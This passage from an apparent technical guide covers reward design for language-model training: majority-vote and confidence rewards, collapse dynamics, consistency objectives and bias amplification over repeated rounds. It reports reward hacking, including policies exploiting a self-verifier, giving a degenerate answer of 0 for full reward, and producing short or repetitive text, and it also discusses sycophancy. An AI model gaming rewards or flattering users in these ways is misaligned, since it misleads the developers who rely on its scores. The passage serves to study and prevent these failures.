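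For tasks without known answers, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the policy's answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family. The warning sign is that the training judge's score rises while the stronger judge's score falls. A constant gap between the scores can simply mean that one judge is more generous. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses the unanimous verdicts of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as a better reference, though not as the truth. Individually, these models scored 79.4 to 81.3 out of 100 on macro F1 against human graders in medicine and science. Even when the training and reference scores rise together, the judges may be making the same mistake, so someone who knows the subject should grade a sample of the answers.

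## Using the model's agreement or confidence as the reward

A developer can also use the policy's agreement or confidence as the reward, without a judge. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) calls these rewards intrinsic because they come only from the policy's own probabilities. They don't require known answers, but they rise whenever the policy becomes more certain, whether or not it is right.

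### What agreement and confidence measure

In majority voting, the model samples several answers to one question. Each answer that matches the most frequent one earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), a method from 2025, trains on this reward. A program must be able to compare the final answers, so the method suits mathematics and multiple-choice questions better than essays.

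Voting helps when wrong answers differ from one another. Suppose a policy answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time. The vote over a large sample is then almost always right, even though most individual answers are wrong, and training on it can raise accuracy on that question towards 100%. If one wrong answer is more common than the correct one, the same training lowers accuracy towards 0%. If the only effect of training were to make the policy always give its initial most frequent answer to each question, its final accuracy would equal the share of questions on which that answer was correct.

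Confidence rewards use the probabilities that a model assigns to its tokens. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, Van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) had a frozen copy of a model write ten responses to each question. They measured the confidence of each response as the difference in probability between the model's first and second choices of token, averaged over the tokens of the final answer. They then trained a reward model to prefer the more confident responses and used it to train the policy.

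A version of Qwen2.5-7B improved from 53.7% to 58.6% accuracy on GSM8K but fell from 79.4% to 78.1% on MultiArith, another set of arithmetic problems. Using DPO on the same preferences lowered accuracy on both. Picking the most confident of ten answers from the untrained model already gave 58.5% on GSM8K, so the training mainly taught the policy to match in one attempt the accuracy it could already reach by selecting from ten. The confidence scores came from a frozen model, so the policy couldn't raise its reward simply by becoming more certain, as it can with most of the rewards below.

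### How each step strengthens the leading answer

He and colleagues derive the effect of majority voting from the formula for the optimal policy, $\pi^*\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$. They use the current policy as the reference for each new step. The reward is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for every other, so the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ is either $e^{1/\beta}$ or 1. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the policy gives the majority answer at step $k$. A full step, which goes all the way to the optimum for that step's reward, gives

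$$p_{k+1}=\frac{p_k\,e^{1/\beta}}{p_k\,e^{1/\beta}+(1-p_k)}$$

Dividing this by $1-p_{k+1}$ turns it into a statement about odds:

$$\frac{p_{k+1}}{1-p_{k+1}}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}$$

Each full step therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, even if that answer is wrong.

Suppose $e^{1/\beta}=2$, so $\beta\approx1.44$. A wrong answer starts with a probability of 0.40, the correct answer with 0.35, and other answers share the remaining 0.25.

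| Full steps | Wrong majority answer | Correct answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Five steps of training have turned the wrong answer's lead of five percentage points into near certainty. If a program had rewarded the correct answer instead, the same five steps would have raised that answer's probability from 0.35 to about 0.95. Training on the vote also makes the mistake harder to repair later. A sample of eight answers includes the correct one 97% of the time before training but only 19% of the time after five steps, so even perfect feedback would rarely be able to reward a correct answer.

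### Whether agreement must become complete

He et al. prove that the majority answer's probability converges to 1 under two assumptions, one of which is that the majority answer never changes during training. They checked this assumption on four problems with 1,024 samples each, and it held. The majority answer's share rose from 7–15% to more than 98% within 50 steps.

Their main runs used only eight samples per problem, which makes a close vote unpredictable. In the example above, the correct answer would win more than 40% of eight-sample votes if the other answers are scattered and ties are broken at random. A few early wins could put it permanently ahead. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) models majority-vote training as a race between the leading answers whose outcome is fixed early.

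The theorem also assumes that the majority answer's probability increases at every step, which alone does not guarantee convergence to 1. For example, a probability that starts at 0.40, rises by 0.05, and then rises by half as much at each later step never reaches 0.50. The proof in the paper's appendix establishes convergence to 1 under a stronger condition, that each update covers at least a fixed fraction $\eta_{\min}>0$ of the distance to the full step's result.

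The theorem's convergence rate of $e^{-1/\beta}$ holds only for full steps. Near the end of training, partial steps multiply the remaining distance from 1 by about $1-\eta_{\min}(1-e^{-1/\beta})$. If $e^{1/\beta}=2$, each full step halves the distance, while a step that goes a tenth of the way reduces it by only 5%.

Real updates may not satisfy even the stronger condition. The runs used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average reward for that question's answers, and divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. When all the answers agree, there is no update. Once the majority answer has a probability of 99%, eight samples all agree 92% of the time, so updates become rare.

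Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, calculates the average update for a question with two possible answers and three samples. The log-odds of an answer with probability $p$ change in proportion to

$$F=p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

This is positive when $p$ is above one half and negative when $p$ is below it, so the leading answer's probability still approaches 1. But when $p$ is close to 1, $F$ is roughly $1-p$, and the distance from 1 shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of steps, much more slowly than the theorem's geometric rate.

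If the reference policy stays fixed at the original model, the optimum multiplies the original odds by $e^{1/\beta}$ only once, however long training lasts. With a factor of 2, the wrong answer in the example would stop at a probability of 0.57. The default runs had no KL penalty to keep the policy near the original model. When the researchers added one with $\beta=0.005$, it delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. A simpler explanation than theirs is that the penalty was too weak, since at that value of $\beta$ even the optimum multiplies the odds by $e^{200}$. They suggest that the penalty and the reward pulled the policy in different directions.

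### Rise and fall on a large collection

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a collection of about 17,000 mathematics problems, and tested it on three sets of competition problems. Early in training, using the majority vote as the reward matched or beat training on the known answers. Accuracy then fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising.

Tuning affected how soon the policy collapsed. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples per problem, and within 220 with 16. A larger sample makes the vote more reliable, but it also pushes the policy more consistently towards the most common answer. Even with the most stable settings combined, the policy collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

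*JURY-RL* (2026) points out that GRPO makes this worse as agreement grows. If seven of eight answers agree, each of the seven gets an adjusted reward of +0.38 and the eighth gets −2.65. If the eighth is correct, the update strongly discourages a correct answer. As the group gets larger, the penalty on a single disagreeing answer grows, while the reward for each agreeing answer shrinks towards zero.

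The researchers also compared five intrinsic rewards, tuning each one separately.

| Reward | What earns a high reward | How the policy failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Giving the most frequent final answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Predictions far from an even spread over the vocabulary | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high product of the token probabilities | Very short answers |
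| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability of the chosen tokens | Repetitive text |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next token | Repetitive text |

Multiplying token probabilities favors short answers. If every token has a probability of 0.95, the product is 0.36 for a 20-token answer and 0.006 for a 100-token answer, so the shorter answer's reward is about 60 times as large. Averaging over tokens removes this advantage, but the policy can then raise its average by repeating itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. These failures happened in addition to sharpening, so a developer who uses a confidence reward should monitor the length and repetitiveness of answers as well as their accuracy.

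### How training on one problem affects others

To see sharpening in isolation, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems from the MATH-500 test, using trajectory-level entropy as the reward. Before and after training, they checked the model's greedy answer, which it produces by always choosing the most probable token. In 22 cases, the answer's correctness didn't change and the model only became more confident. Two answers went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The outcome depended largely on whether the sample with the highest reward was usually correct.

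The effect on other problems was less predictable. The researchers chose six problems on which the most rewarded answer was mostly wrong and trained the model on each separately. Its answers to two test problems it had not trained on nevertheless went from wrong to right. The same two had improved when the model trained on them directly, so its confident answers to them were already mostly correct. The experiment shows that sharpening can spread from one problem to another, and that it helps where the model is already usually right when it is confident.

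A larger test used 32 problems from DAPO-17k, selected because the majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, the vote was wrong on all 32, yet accuracy improved on two of the competition sets. Some of this gain may have come from learning the expected answer format, which a model can learn without correct votes.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, give a more general explanation. Each training step adds up the updates from a batch of problems and applies the sum to shared parameters. In their measurements with batches of 64 to 128, a problem's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong vote therefore hardly changes the model's output on its own problem, but wrong votes on many problems do harm if they push the parameters in the same direction.

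One study found that, at the start of training, using majority votes as the reward mostly led to the same updates as using known answers. It calculated the update for the same set of answers twice, once with each reward, on five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. After correcting for sampling noise, the two updates pointed in the same direction within the margin of error. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority was wrong on 76 of 256 problems, but the vote-based update still raised the expected accuracy on 82% of those 76.

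They also introduced errors deliberately. If one flips a share $\varepsilon$ of the correct-or-wrong labels at random, the expected update is

$$(1-2\varepsilon)\,G$$

where $G$ is the update from the true labels. Flipping 30% reduces the expected update to 40% of its size but leaves its direction unchanged, and the measurements agreed. When the researchers instead flipped the same share by a fixed rule, targeting the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones, the direction changed substantially. As with a judge's mistakes, random errors largely cancel and systematic ones add up.

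Although the two kinds of training produce similar updates, training on known answers still gave better results on new problems. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail when errors are shared, as with widespread misconceptions, or when training repeats the same problems until errors accumulate.

### Whether collapse is inevitable

Several of He and colleagues' runs did not collapse, although they conclude that every intrinsic method eventually does, whatever the settings. Training on 32 or 128 problems from DAPO-17k stayed stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to reward hacking. The results for 32 and 512 problems held for all three random seeds. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, a mathematics competition, was also stable and improved accuracy on those problems and on a separate test. Majority voting with eight or fewer samples per problem did not collapse during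 a full pass through DAPO-17k.

The starting model also mattered. Reward accuracy is the share of answers for which the vote and the known answer give the same reward. It stayed above 80% throughout training for a Qwen2.5 model that had first learned from the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, but fell almost to zero by step 200 for the corresponding base model.

Some runs stayed stable for a few hundred steps, which contradicts the claim that every setting tested eventually failed, although those runs might have collapsed later. The theorem doesn't resolve this. It describes the model's answers to each problem concentrating on the leading one, which doesn't explain why training on a larger set of problems would make collapse more likely.

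Ding offers an explanation. Suppose that each problem $i$ has two possible answers, and that its log-odds are

$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v$$

The number $u_i$ applies only to that problem, while $v$ represents a tendency that all the problems share, such as a preference for a particular number, and $\lambda$ is the strength of that tendency's influence. With $N$ problems, each $u_i$ receives only $1/N$ of the updates, but $v$ receives updates from every problem. The model settles on an answer to each problem quickly when $N$ is small, but takes longer when $N$ is large, which gives the shared tendency time to grow until it overrides the individual $u_i$.

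The tendency grows only while the model is uncertain. With three samples per problem, a small common push grows if the leading answers have probabilities below about 79%, and fades if they are above it. The model predicts collapse above a critical number of problems,

$$N_c\simeq\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,G}$$

where $\delta$ is the initial size of the shared tendency and $G$ is smaller for more confident models. Doubling $\lambda$ therefore reduces the safe number of problems to roughly a quarter. In simulations, models that started out confident did not collapse even under much longer training.

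In a small Transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models), removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it made the model collapse again. But predictions made from the network before training underestimated the risk, partly because its internal representations changed as it learned. Developers can't yet calculate a safe size for a collection of problems, and the threshold between 128 and 512 problems applies to one model and one source of problems.

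*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example of this kind of collapse. After 846 steps of majority-vote training on science problems, Qwen2.5-3B calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose but gave 0 as its final answer. It also gave 0 on a problem about a rotating wheel after deriving the correct expression. All the sampled answers to each problem matched, so both zeros received the full reward. A developer can check for this without knowing the correct answers by counting how often the same final answer appears across unrelated problems.

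These results are compatible with Wilson and colleagues' finding that wrong votes cancel, because they measured the updates early in training. Errors that start out unrelated can become systematic once the policy acquires a habit that its answers share. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes safeguards that try to intervene before this happens, such as TTRL-Guard, which detects when correct answers are disappearing from the votes. These safeguards can delay a wrong majority, but they still get their reward from the model's own answers.

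Even when training doesn't collapse, it may not help. *From the Inside Out* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the problems of AIME 2024, the kind of small test set that He and colleagues consider safe. Agreement rose much faster than in training on known answers, but the extra agreement didn't improve accuracy.

Yet He and colleagues report a large gain on the same competition, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B reaching an average accuracy of 68.1% after majority-vote training on its 30 problems. The original model's majority vote over 1,024 samples scored 50.8%, so sharpening each problem separately could not have produced this result. Training must have changed some of the majority answers, which the theorem assumes never happens. The researchers note a concern that Qwen models may have seen some benchmark problems in earlier training, so the gain may be partly due to the model recalling those problems.

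### The Model Collapse Step

He et al. compare starting models by how long they train before collapsing. They define the Model Collapse Step as the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. A model whose confident answers are usually correct should collapse later. Among seven models from three families, those that collapsed later generally gained more from subsequent training on known answers. The Model Collapse Step predicted these gains at least as well as the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 did.

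To shorten the test, the researchers chose settings that speed up collapse, and the seven models failed after 14 to 195 steps. The test used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training every model on known answers. It is therefore an efficient way to choose between several candidates, although seven models are too few to establish how reliable the ranking is.

The test as defined needs some labelled problems, because reward accuracy compares the votes with known answers, although the paper says the test doesn't need them. A sample should be enough, because training itself doesn't use the labels. The test measures how suitable a model is for mathematics training, and its result may not carry over to a subject on which the model saw little data.

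### Consistency as an aim in itself

Majority voting rewards agreement between several answers to one question. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for training on consistency between answers to different but related questions. Many faults don't show in a single answer. A sycophantic model, for example, may give reasonable-sounding replies to two users with opposite views, and only comparing the replies shows that it changed its answer to please them. A model that learns a new fact should also stop accepting statements that contradict it.

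The authors express such requirements as a function $\phi$ that is 0 when a set of answers is consistent and −1 when it is not. One way to train on it is to add its average to an ordinary objective $\mathcal{L}$:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x_{1:n},y_{1:n})\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x_{1:n}$ are the related questions, $y_{1:n}$ are the model's answers, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of consistency. The argument for this approach is that people can often say how two answers should relate without knowing either one. For example, a model should give the same boiling point for a liquid whether or not the user mentions an opinion. A contradiction also proves that at least one answer is wrong, which a vote does not.

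If a model says that one river is longer than another, and says the opposite when the question is reversed, the contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong. Training can remove it by changing either answer to agree with the other. A policy could also satisfy the consistency condition $\phi$ by always giving the same vague reply. Pres and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend combining consistency training with an objective that rewards helpful and specific answers. They also cite experiments in which consistency training made sycophancy worse in models built to study it, and they warn that too much consistency could make a model rigid where context should matter.

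Their proposal is therefore stronger as a supplement to other feedback than as a replacement for it. The ordinary objective ties the answers to correct examples or a separate reward, which majority voting alone does not do. Training for consistency then extends what the model learned from those examples or that reward to related questions.

### Rewards that bring in outside information

He and colleagues contrast intrinsic rewards with external ones, which depend on something other than the model's probabilities. A program can run generated code against tests. A proof assistant such as Lean checks in seconds whether each step of a formal proof follows from the rules, even if the proof took weeks to find. A developer can also hide the next word of an ordinary document and reward the model for predicting it.

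These checks can correct a confident mistake. A wrong program fails its test even if the policy produces it 96% of the time, and the rare correct one passes. The checks also stay equally strict as the policy changes. But they are only as good as their specifications. Code can pass an incomplete set of tests, and a valid proof doesn't answer the original question if the formal statement mistranslates it.

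*JURY-RL* combines voting with formal proof, which supplies outside information. The vote only selects which answer to check. The outcome of the proof determines the reward, so agreement alone is not rewarded. If verification fails, a substitute reward that sums to zero across the group lets the policy keep learning from the remaining answers.

He and colleagues tested an external reward on the number puzzle Countdown, where finding a solution can be hard but checking one takes only simple arithmetic. They trained two Qwen3 base models on 4,000 puzzles. Each model proposed an expression, then followed a checking prompt and answered true or false. This self-verification worked much better than rewarding confidence, and true accuracy kept rising.

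The researchers classify this reward as external because the rules of arithmetic do not depend on the model. But the model applies those rules itself and can make mistakes, even when the puzzle has a definite answer. Around step 200, reward accuracy fell as the policy began to exploit the verifier, then recovered to somewhat above 50%. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, whereas a calculator's result would not depend on a prompt's wording. An instruction-tuned version succeeded with both prompts, and its accuracy rose from above 60% to over 80%.

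Self-verification is therefore more like the reference-free judging that Simonds and colleagues tested on the same puzzle than like running code. For Countdown, a developer can replace the model's verdict with a short program that checks whether the expression uses each number exactly once and reaches the target.

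## Repeating the training over several rounds

Developers often repeat training on model feedback, using the updated model to write the answers for the next round, as Yuan and colleagues did in their self-rewarding experiment. Any tendency in those answers, such as flattery or long-windedness, then enters the next model's training data. Sharpening within a single run and the inflated scores that Xu and colleagues measured during self-refinement suggest that the tendency will grow. In experiments over several rounds, it grew in some cases and stayed level or faded in others.

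### A chain of learners and its prior

Cognitive scientists studied a similar process, called iterated learning, long before today's large language models. Each learner learns from the output of the one before. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, used it to study how languages change over generations. Their learners all start with the same prior $P(h)$ over hypotheses $h$, such as the rules of a language. Each learner sees some data $d$, uses Bayes' rule to compute the posterior $P(h\mid d)$, chooses a hypothesis and produces data from it for the next learner.

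Suppose each learner samples, choosing a hypothesis with a probability equal to its posterior. If one learner's choices follow the prior, the next learner's do too:

$$\sum_d P(h'\mid d)\,P(d)=\sum_d P(d\mid h')\,P(h')=P(h')$$

The first step is Bayes' rule, and the second holds because the probabilities of all possible data under $h'$ add up to one. A chain that has reached the prior therefore stays there. Griffiths and Kalish also show that it gets there from any starting point, as long as each learner can end up with a different hypothesis from the previous learner's. Unlike the prior, which influences every learner, the original data influence only the first few.

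Their example has two hypotheses, A and B, with a prior of 60% for A. Each learner sees one example. Half of all examples fit both hypotheses equally well, and the other half point to the previous learner's hypothesis 95% of the time. After an example that points to A, the posterior for A is 96.6%. After one that points to B it is 7.3%, and after an uninformative one it stays at 60%. If the first learner holds B, the next one chooses A with probability

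$$0.5\times0.60+0.025\times0.966+0.475\times0.073\approx0.36$$

The table continues the chain and compares it with learners who always choose the hypothesis with the highest posterior.

| Learners after the first | Chance of A when learners sample | Chance of A when learners choose the likeliest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 53% |
| 2 | 50% | 76% |
| 3 | 56% | 87% |
| 5 | 59% | 94% |
| In the long run | 60% | 95% |

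Learners who choose the likeliest hypothesis exaggerate the prior, because they choose A whenever an example is uninformative. The long-run figure is 95% whenever the prior for A is between 50% and 95%, even if it is only 51%.

The chain moves more slowly when each learner sees more data. If each sampling learner here saw ten examples instead of one, the chain would still end at 60%, but it would need more than 40 rounds to cover half the distance. A developer who ran five rounds would see hardly any change.

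### Applying the result to language models

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) apply this analysis to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*. They assume that each model in the chain selects the most likely hypothesis. They also add an "interaction phase", in which a task or filter rules out some hypotheses before the model writes data for the next model. They prove that the chain ends with all its probability on one hypothesis, which is a local maximum of the prior among the hypotheses that the task or filter allows.

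This conclusion is stronger than Griffiths and Kalish's. In their example the chain stays at 95%, because a misleading example can always switch a learner back to B. Ren and colleagues assume each round has enough data to remove such accidents. But they acknowledge that change is then slow, because with that much data each model mostly copies the previous one. The theorem establishes which tendency eventually dominates, but not whether its effect will be noticeable within the few rounds that developers run.

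Several of its other assumptions may fail in training. It assumes that all the learners share one prior, which is true if every round restarts from the same weights but not if each round continues from the previous round's weights. It also assumes Bayesian updating, which fine-tuning only roughly resembles because developers usually stop before the model has fully learned its data. Finally, it assumes that the judge excludes hypotheses, whereas a real judge re-ranks answers.

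It is also unclear whether models sample a hypothesis or choose the most likely one. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) presents a method for determining which a given model does. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses such chains to measure a model's prior, but notes that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners.

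Ren and colleagues first tested the theory without changing any parameters. A model saw examples of which objects turn on a light, worked out a rule and wrote new examples for the next copy. The researchers planted a bias by naming one object "screen" and adding an unrelated instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. When the examples gave little evidence against this bias, the belief that the screen was "off" became nearly certain at five of the six bias strengths tested. The pattern also held when different models took turns, so the effect does not require identical priors.

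They then trained Llama 2 7B with DPO over many rounds, using another model as a judge to rank the answers by helpfulness. The trained model's answers grew much longer than those of a model trained with ordinary RLHF. This fits the theory, but the judge may have preferred long answers, and the experiment did not separate the effect of the judge's preference from that of the policy's prior.

### What ten rounds did to a model's language

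*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) measured which features of language survive repeated training. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B for ten rounds. In each round, the latest model wrote 50,000 passages, and they trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. The basic version used no judge or reward.

Rare constructions disappeared first. The researchers divided 50 English sentence constructions into four groups by frequency and measured the variety within each. The rarest group kept 32% of its variety, while the most common group kept 88%. Constructions whose use depends on context, such as rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 rounds on average, compared with 8.7 for basic ones such as subject-verb-object sentences.

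The share of regular forms in a set of 200 English verbs rose from 62% to 87%, and it also rose in German and Turkish. "Wrung" had become "wringed" by the third round, while the much more common "went" mostly remained through all ten.

Compositional systematicity, the degree to which sentences with similar meanings also have similar structures, rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third round, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Accuracy on COGS, a test of interpreting new combinations of familiar words, also rose from 34% to 39% before falling to 21%. A developer who stopped measuring after three rounds would have concluded that the training was helping.

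Guo and colleagues attribute the early rise to pressure towards patterns that are easy to learn, and the later fall to the lack of pressure to communicate. They repeated the experiment with artificial text that was already regular, to check that the rise did not come only from removing irregularities in the original text. Systematicity still rose, but only from 0.52 to 0.54, which is weak evidence of another cause.

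They also interpret a fall in the Zipf exponent, from 1.07 to 0.82, as a narrowing of vocabulary. But the exponent describes how steeply word frequency declines from the most common word to the rarest, so a lower value would normally mean that the model used its words more evenly.

Some of the loss may come from the sampling, which used a temperature of 0.8 and discarded the least likely tokens. A temperature of 0.8 favours likely tokens by raising the odds between any two to the power of 1.25. Even a model that copied its training data perfectly would then turn a 60–40 choice between two words into 78–22 after five rounds and 98–2 after ten. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.5 brought the peak in systematicity forward from the fourth round to the second. A developer who wants to preserve variety should therefore generate training data at a temperature of 1 without discarding tokens,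 then filter out the extra errors this produces.

### Implanted traits that mostly did not grow

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, reached a more reassuring result. ("Idempotent" means repeating an operation changes nothing further.) They gave models one of seven traits: mystical bliss, misalignment, hopelessness, superstitious optimism, sycophancy, pessimism about Nvidia's shares or contempt for humanity. They trained each new model on its predecessor's output. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted a run as amplification if, in the fourth round or later, the score was at least 15 points above the starting model's.

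With supervised fine-tuning on chat answers, traits mostly faded or stayed level, and they grew only in narrow conditions. Superstitious optimism grew when the researchers implanted it with 24 examples, but with 26 it fell almost to zero by the sixth round. When they repeated the 24-example run ten times from the same starting model with new random seeds, the trait never grew. Sycophancy grew in five of ten repeats. When the researchers also retrained the starting model, no repeat showed growth.

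Training on synthetic documents, which resembles pretraining on web text written by models, gave similar results. The researchers tested three of the traits this way and found amplification in 12 of 270 trials (4.4%). The trials covered many combinations of settings, so this rate is not the risk in any particular run. The rate also excludes increases of less than 15 points, and a trait that starts above 85 cannot rise by 15.

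These results seem to conflict with the steady changes that Guo and colleagues found, although both groups restarted from the original model in every round. The theory offers one possible explanation. The original model already favours regular verbs and common constructions, so moving towards its prior strengthens them. An implanted trait is mostly foreign to the original model, so the same movement weakens it. More data per round should slow this change, which fits the finding that the bliss trait stayed level when each round used 250 or 1,000 examples. Neither study tested this explanation, but if it is right, the tendencies most likely to grow are those the original model already has.

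Preference training gave a different result. Roe and colleagues tested four traits with DPO and found that training often amplified them when each round continued from the previous round's weights. Superstitious optimism and bliss kept rising over the rounds, in some runs to an extreme. When every round restarted from the original weights, the traits mostly stayed level or faded.

Instead of using a judge, Roe and colleagues always labelled the latest model's answer as preferred and the original model's as rejected, whatever their quality. They meant this to represent users who consistently prefer newer models. The experiment shows what happens if such a preference exists, but not whether a judge would show it. A judge that marked down superstition would push the training in the opposite direction. One with strong self-preference might produce a similar preference to the imposed one if it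 compared its own answers with an older model's.

Where traits did grow, the answers usually got worse. Some fine-tuned models ended up writing little but emojis. Models trained by continued DPO remained more coherent, but their sentences became very short. A developer can therefore look for shrinking sentences even when a judge's coherence scores remain high. The study used small datasets, two model families and only 12 test questions per trait.

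### Restarting or continuing

A simple calculation shows why the starting weights made such a difference. Let $x_n$ be how far the model has moved from the original towards the trait after round $n$, measured in log-odds. The pairs contrast the latest model with the original, so their push grows with $x_n$. If one round of training produces a shift of $g\,x_n$, then

$$\text{restarting: } x_{n+1}=g\,x_n\qquad\qquad\text{continuing: } x_{n+1}=(1+g)\,x_n$$

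With $g=0.8$, five rounds of restarting reduce the shift to a third of its original size, while five rounds of continuing multiply it by 19. In practice, the growth slows as the trait nears its maximum. If training is strong enough for $g$ to exceed 1, the trait grows even with restarts. Roe and colleagues found one case of this, with a large dataset and a constant learning rate, though the growth stopped after the second round.

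A judge with a fixed bias shifts the model by about the same amount in every round. These shifts add up when each round continues from the previous round's model, but restarting from the original model applies the shift only once. Restarting therefore limits the effect of the bias without removing it. It also loses any useful learning that the new data don't pass on, and each round has to relearn the rest. Continuing may be worth the risk for a few rounds with a well-tested judge, but restarting is safer for regular updates based on user ratings.

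A developer who continues training can't rely on balanced preference data to undo a bias later. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B on different mixtures of survey answers typical of Democrats and Republicans. The resulting models ranged from never agreeing with the Democratic answers to nearly always agreeing. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture brought every model back to equal agreement with both sides. DPO on an even mixture left most of the original leaning in place, and the most one-sided models needed a clear majority of opposing answers. Supervised fine-tuning on balanced examples is therefore the better repair if restarting is too expensive.

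### Keeping earlier data and mixing in human text

Researchers have mostly studied human data as a remedy for model collapse, the loss of quality and variety when models train on their own output. Roe and colleagues cite two papers from 2024 that found that mixing real data with synthetic data can prevent collapse.

Preventing collapse does not necessarily stop a bias from growing. Wang (2025), in *Bias Amplification*, trained GPT-2 repeatedly on its own political text, and its output leaned further to the right over the rounds. The bias kept growing even with strategies that reduced collapse, such as preserving and accumulating data. Collapse and bias were associated with different groups of neurons, which suggests that they have separate causes. The effect may differ in size in current models, which are far larger.

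An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a certain tendency never appears in human text, and each newly trained model shows it 1 percentage point more often than its training data does. The developer restarts from the original weights each round and uses only human text in the first round.

| Data in each later round | Tendency after 5 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Only the latest model's output | 5 points | 20 points |
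| Latest output with 10% human text | 4.1 points | 8.8 points |
| Latest output with 50% human text | 1.9 points | 2.0 points |
| All data so far, in equal amounts per round | 2.3 points | 3.6 points |

A fixed share of human text caps the tendency at 10 points when the share is 10% and at 2 points when it is 50%. Keeping all earlier data slows the growth but never quite stops it, because human text makes up a smaller part of the collection each round. None of these choices brings the tendency to zero, since the latest round always adds to it.

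Keeping earlier data made no clear difference in one of Ren and colleagues' experiments. A model wrote 20 acronyms per round, starting from examples of which 10% to 50% were common words. On average, common words made up 85% of its final output when it saw only its latest acronyms, and 84% when it saw a random selection from all the rounds. The experiment used prompting rather than training, and its samples were very small, but the result is a reason to measure the effect of keeping earlier data rather than assume it.

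Human text also helps only with the tendencies it contradicts. To reduce flattery, for example, a developer needs human answers to questions that invite flattery. Encyclopaedia articles would do little, even in large numbers. Roe and colleagues propose alternating DPO with supervised fine-tuning on a fixed, curated dataset, but they have not tested this approach.

### Filtering with an outside check

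A filter can select for the features that repeated training tends to lose. Guo and colleagues had a larger model, Llama 2 13B, score each passage by how well it supported question answering, how consistent it was and how well a summary preserved its meaning. Training on the best 70% kept systematicity at 0.48 after ten rounds, compared with 0.31 without a filter. Keeping a random 70% gave 0.33, so the improvement came from the selection, not from the smaller amount of data. A check with an evaluator from another model family confirmed the effect.

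The filter slowed other changes but did not stop them. With the filter, irregular verb forms declined by 15% instead of 43%. Systematicity also ended above the 0.43 measured in human text, so the filtered language was not simply better preserved.

Ren and colleagues compared a model's own feedback with a check by a program. In their task with the light, each model began with eight examples and revised its rule in every round. The table shows how many of the eight examples the final rule still explained, averaged over ten runs. Mixtral has no result with its own feedback because it failed to follow the instructions too often.

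| Model | No check | Model's own feedback | Program check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, earlier version | 4.8 | 7.0 | 7.7 |
| GPT-3.5, later version | 5.6 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.4 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 5.5 | no result | 6.5 |

The program check did best with every model, but it did not remove the planted belief about the screen. That belief was at least as common with the program check as with no check, because rules that included the belief explained all eight examples as well as rules that left it out.

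The developer can add a criterion to counter a known bias. When Ren and colleagues told the judge in their DPO experiment to prefer concise answers, the policy's answers lengthened more slowly and stayed about as helpful. A stronger version of the instruction made them much less helpful.

Such a filter has to run in every round. In the acronym task, the researchers also tried passing on only acronyms that were not common words. Common words still made up 35% of the acronyms the model wrote next, although its examples contained none. Without the filter, those words would have entered the following round.

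A developer can check whether a known tendency is growing by measuring it in the original model, each round's training data and each new model, using the same questions and the same fixed judge. If the tendency is stronger in the new model than in its training data, the training is amplifying it. If it is stronger in the data than in the model that generated them, the filter or the sampling settings are responsible. One sequence of rounds is not enough to tell, because in Roe and colleagues' experiments the growth often disappeared when they repeated a run with a new random seed.

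## Spending human labels and deciding when to stop

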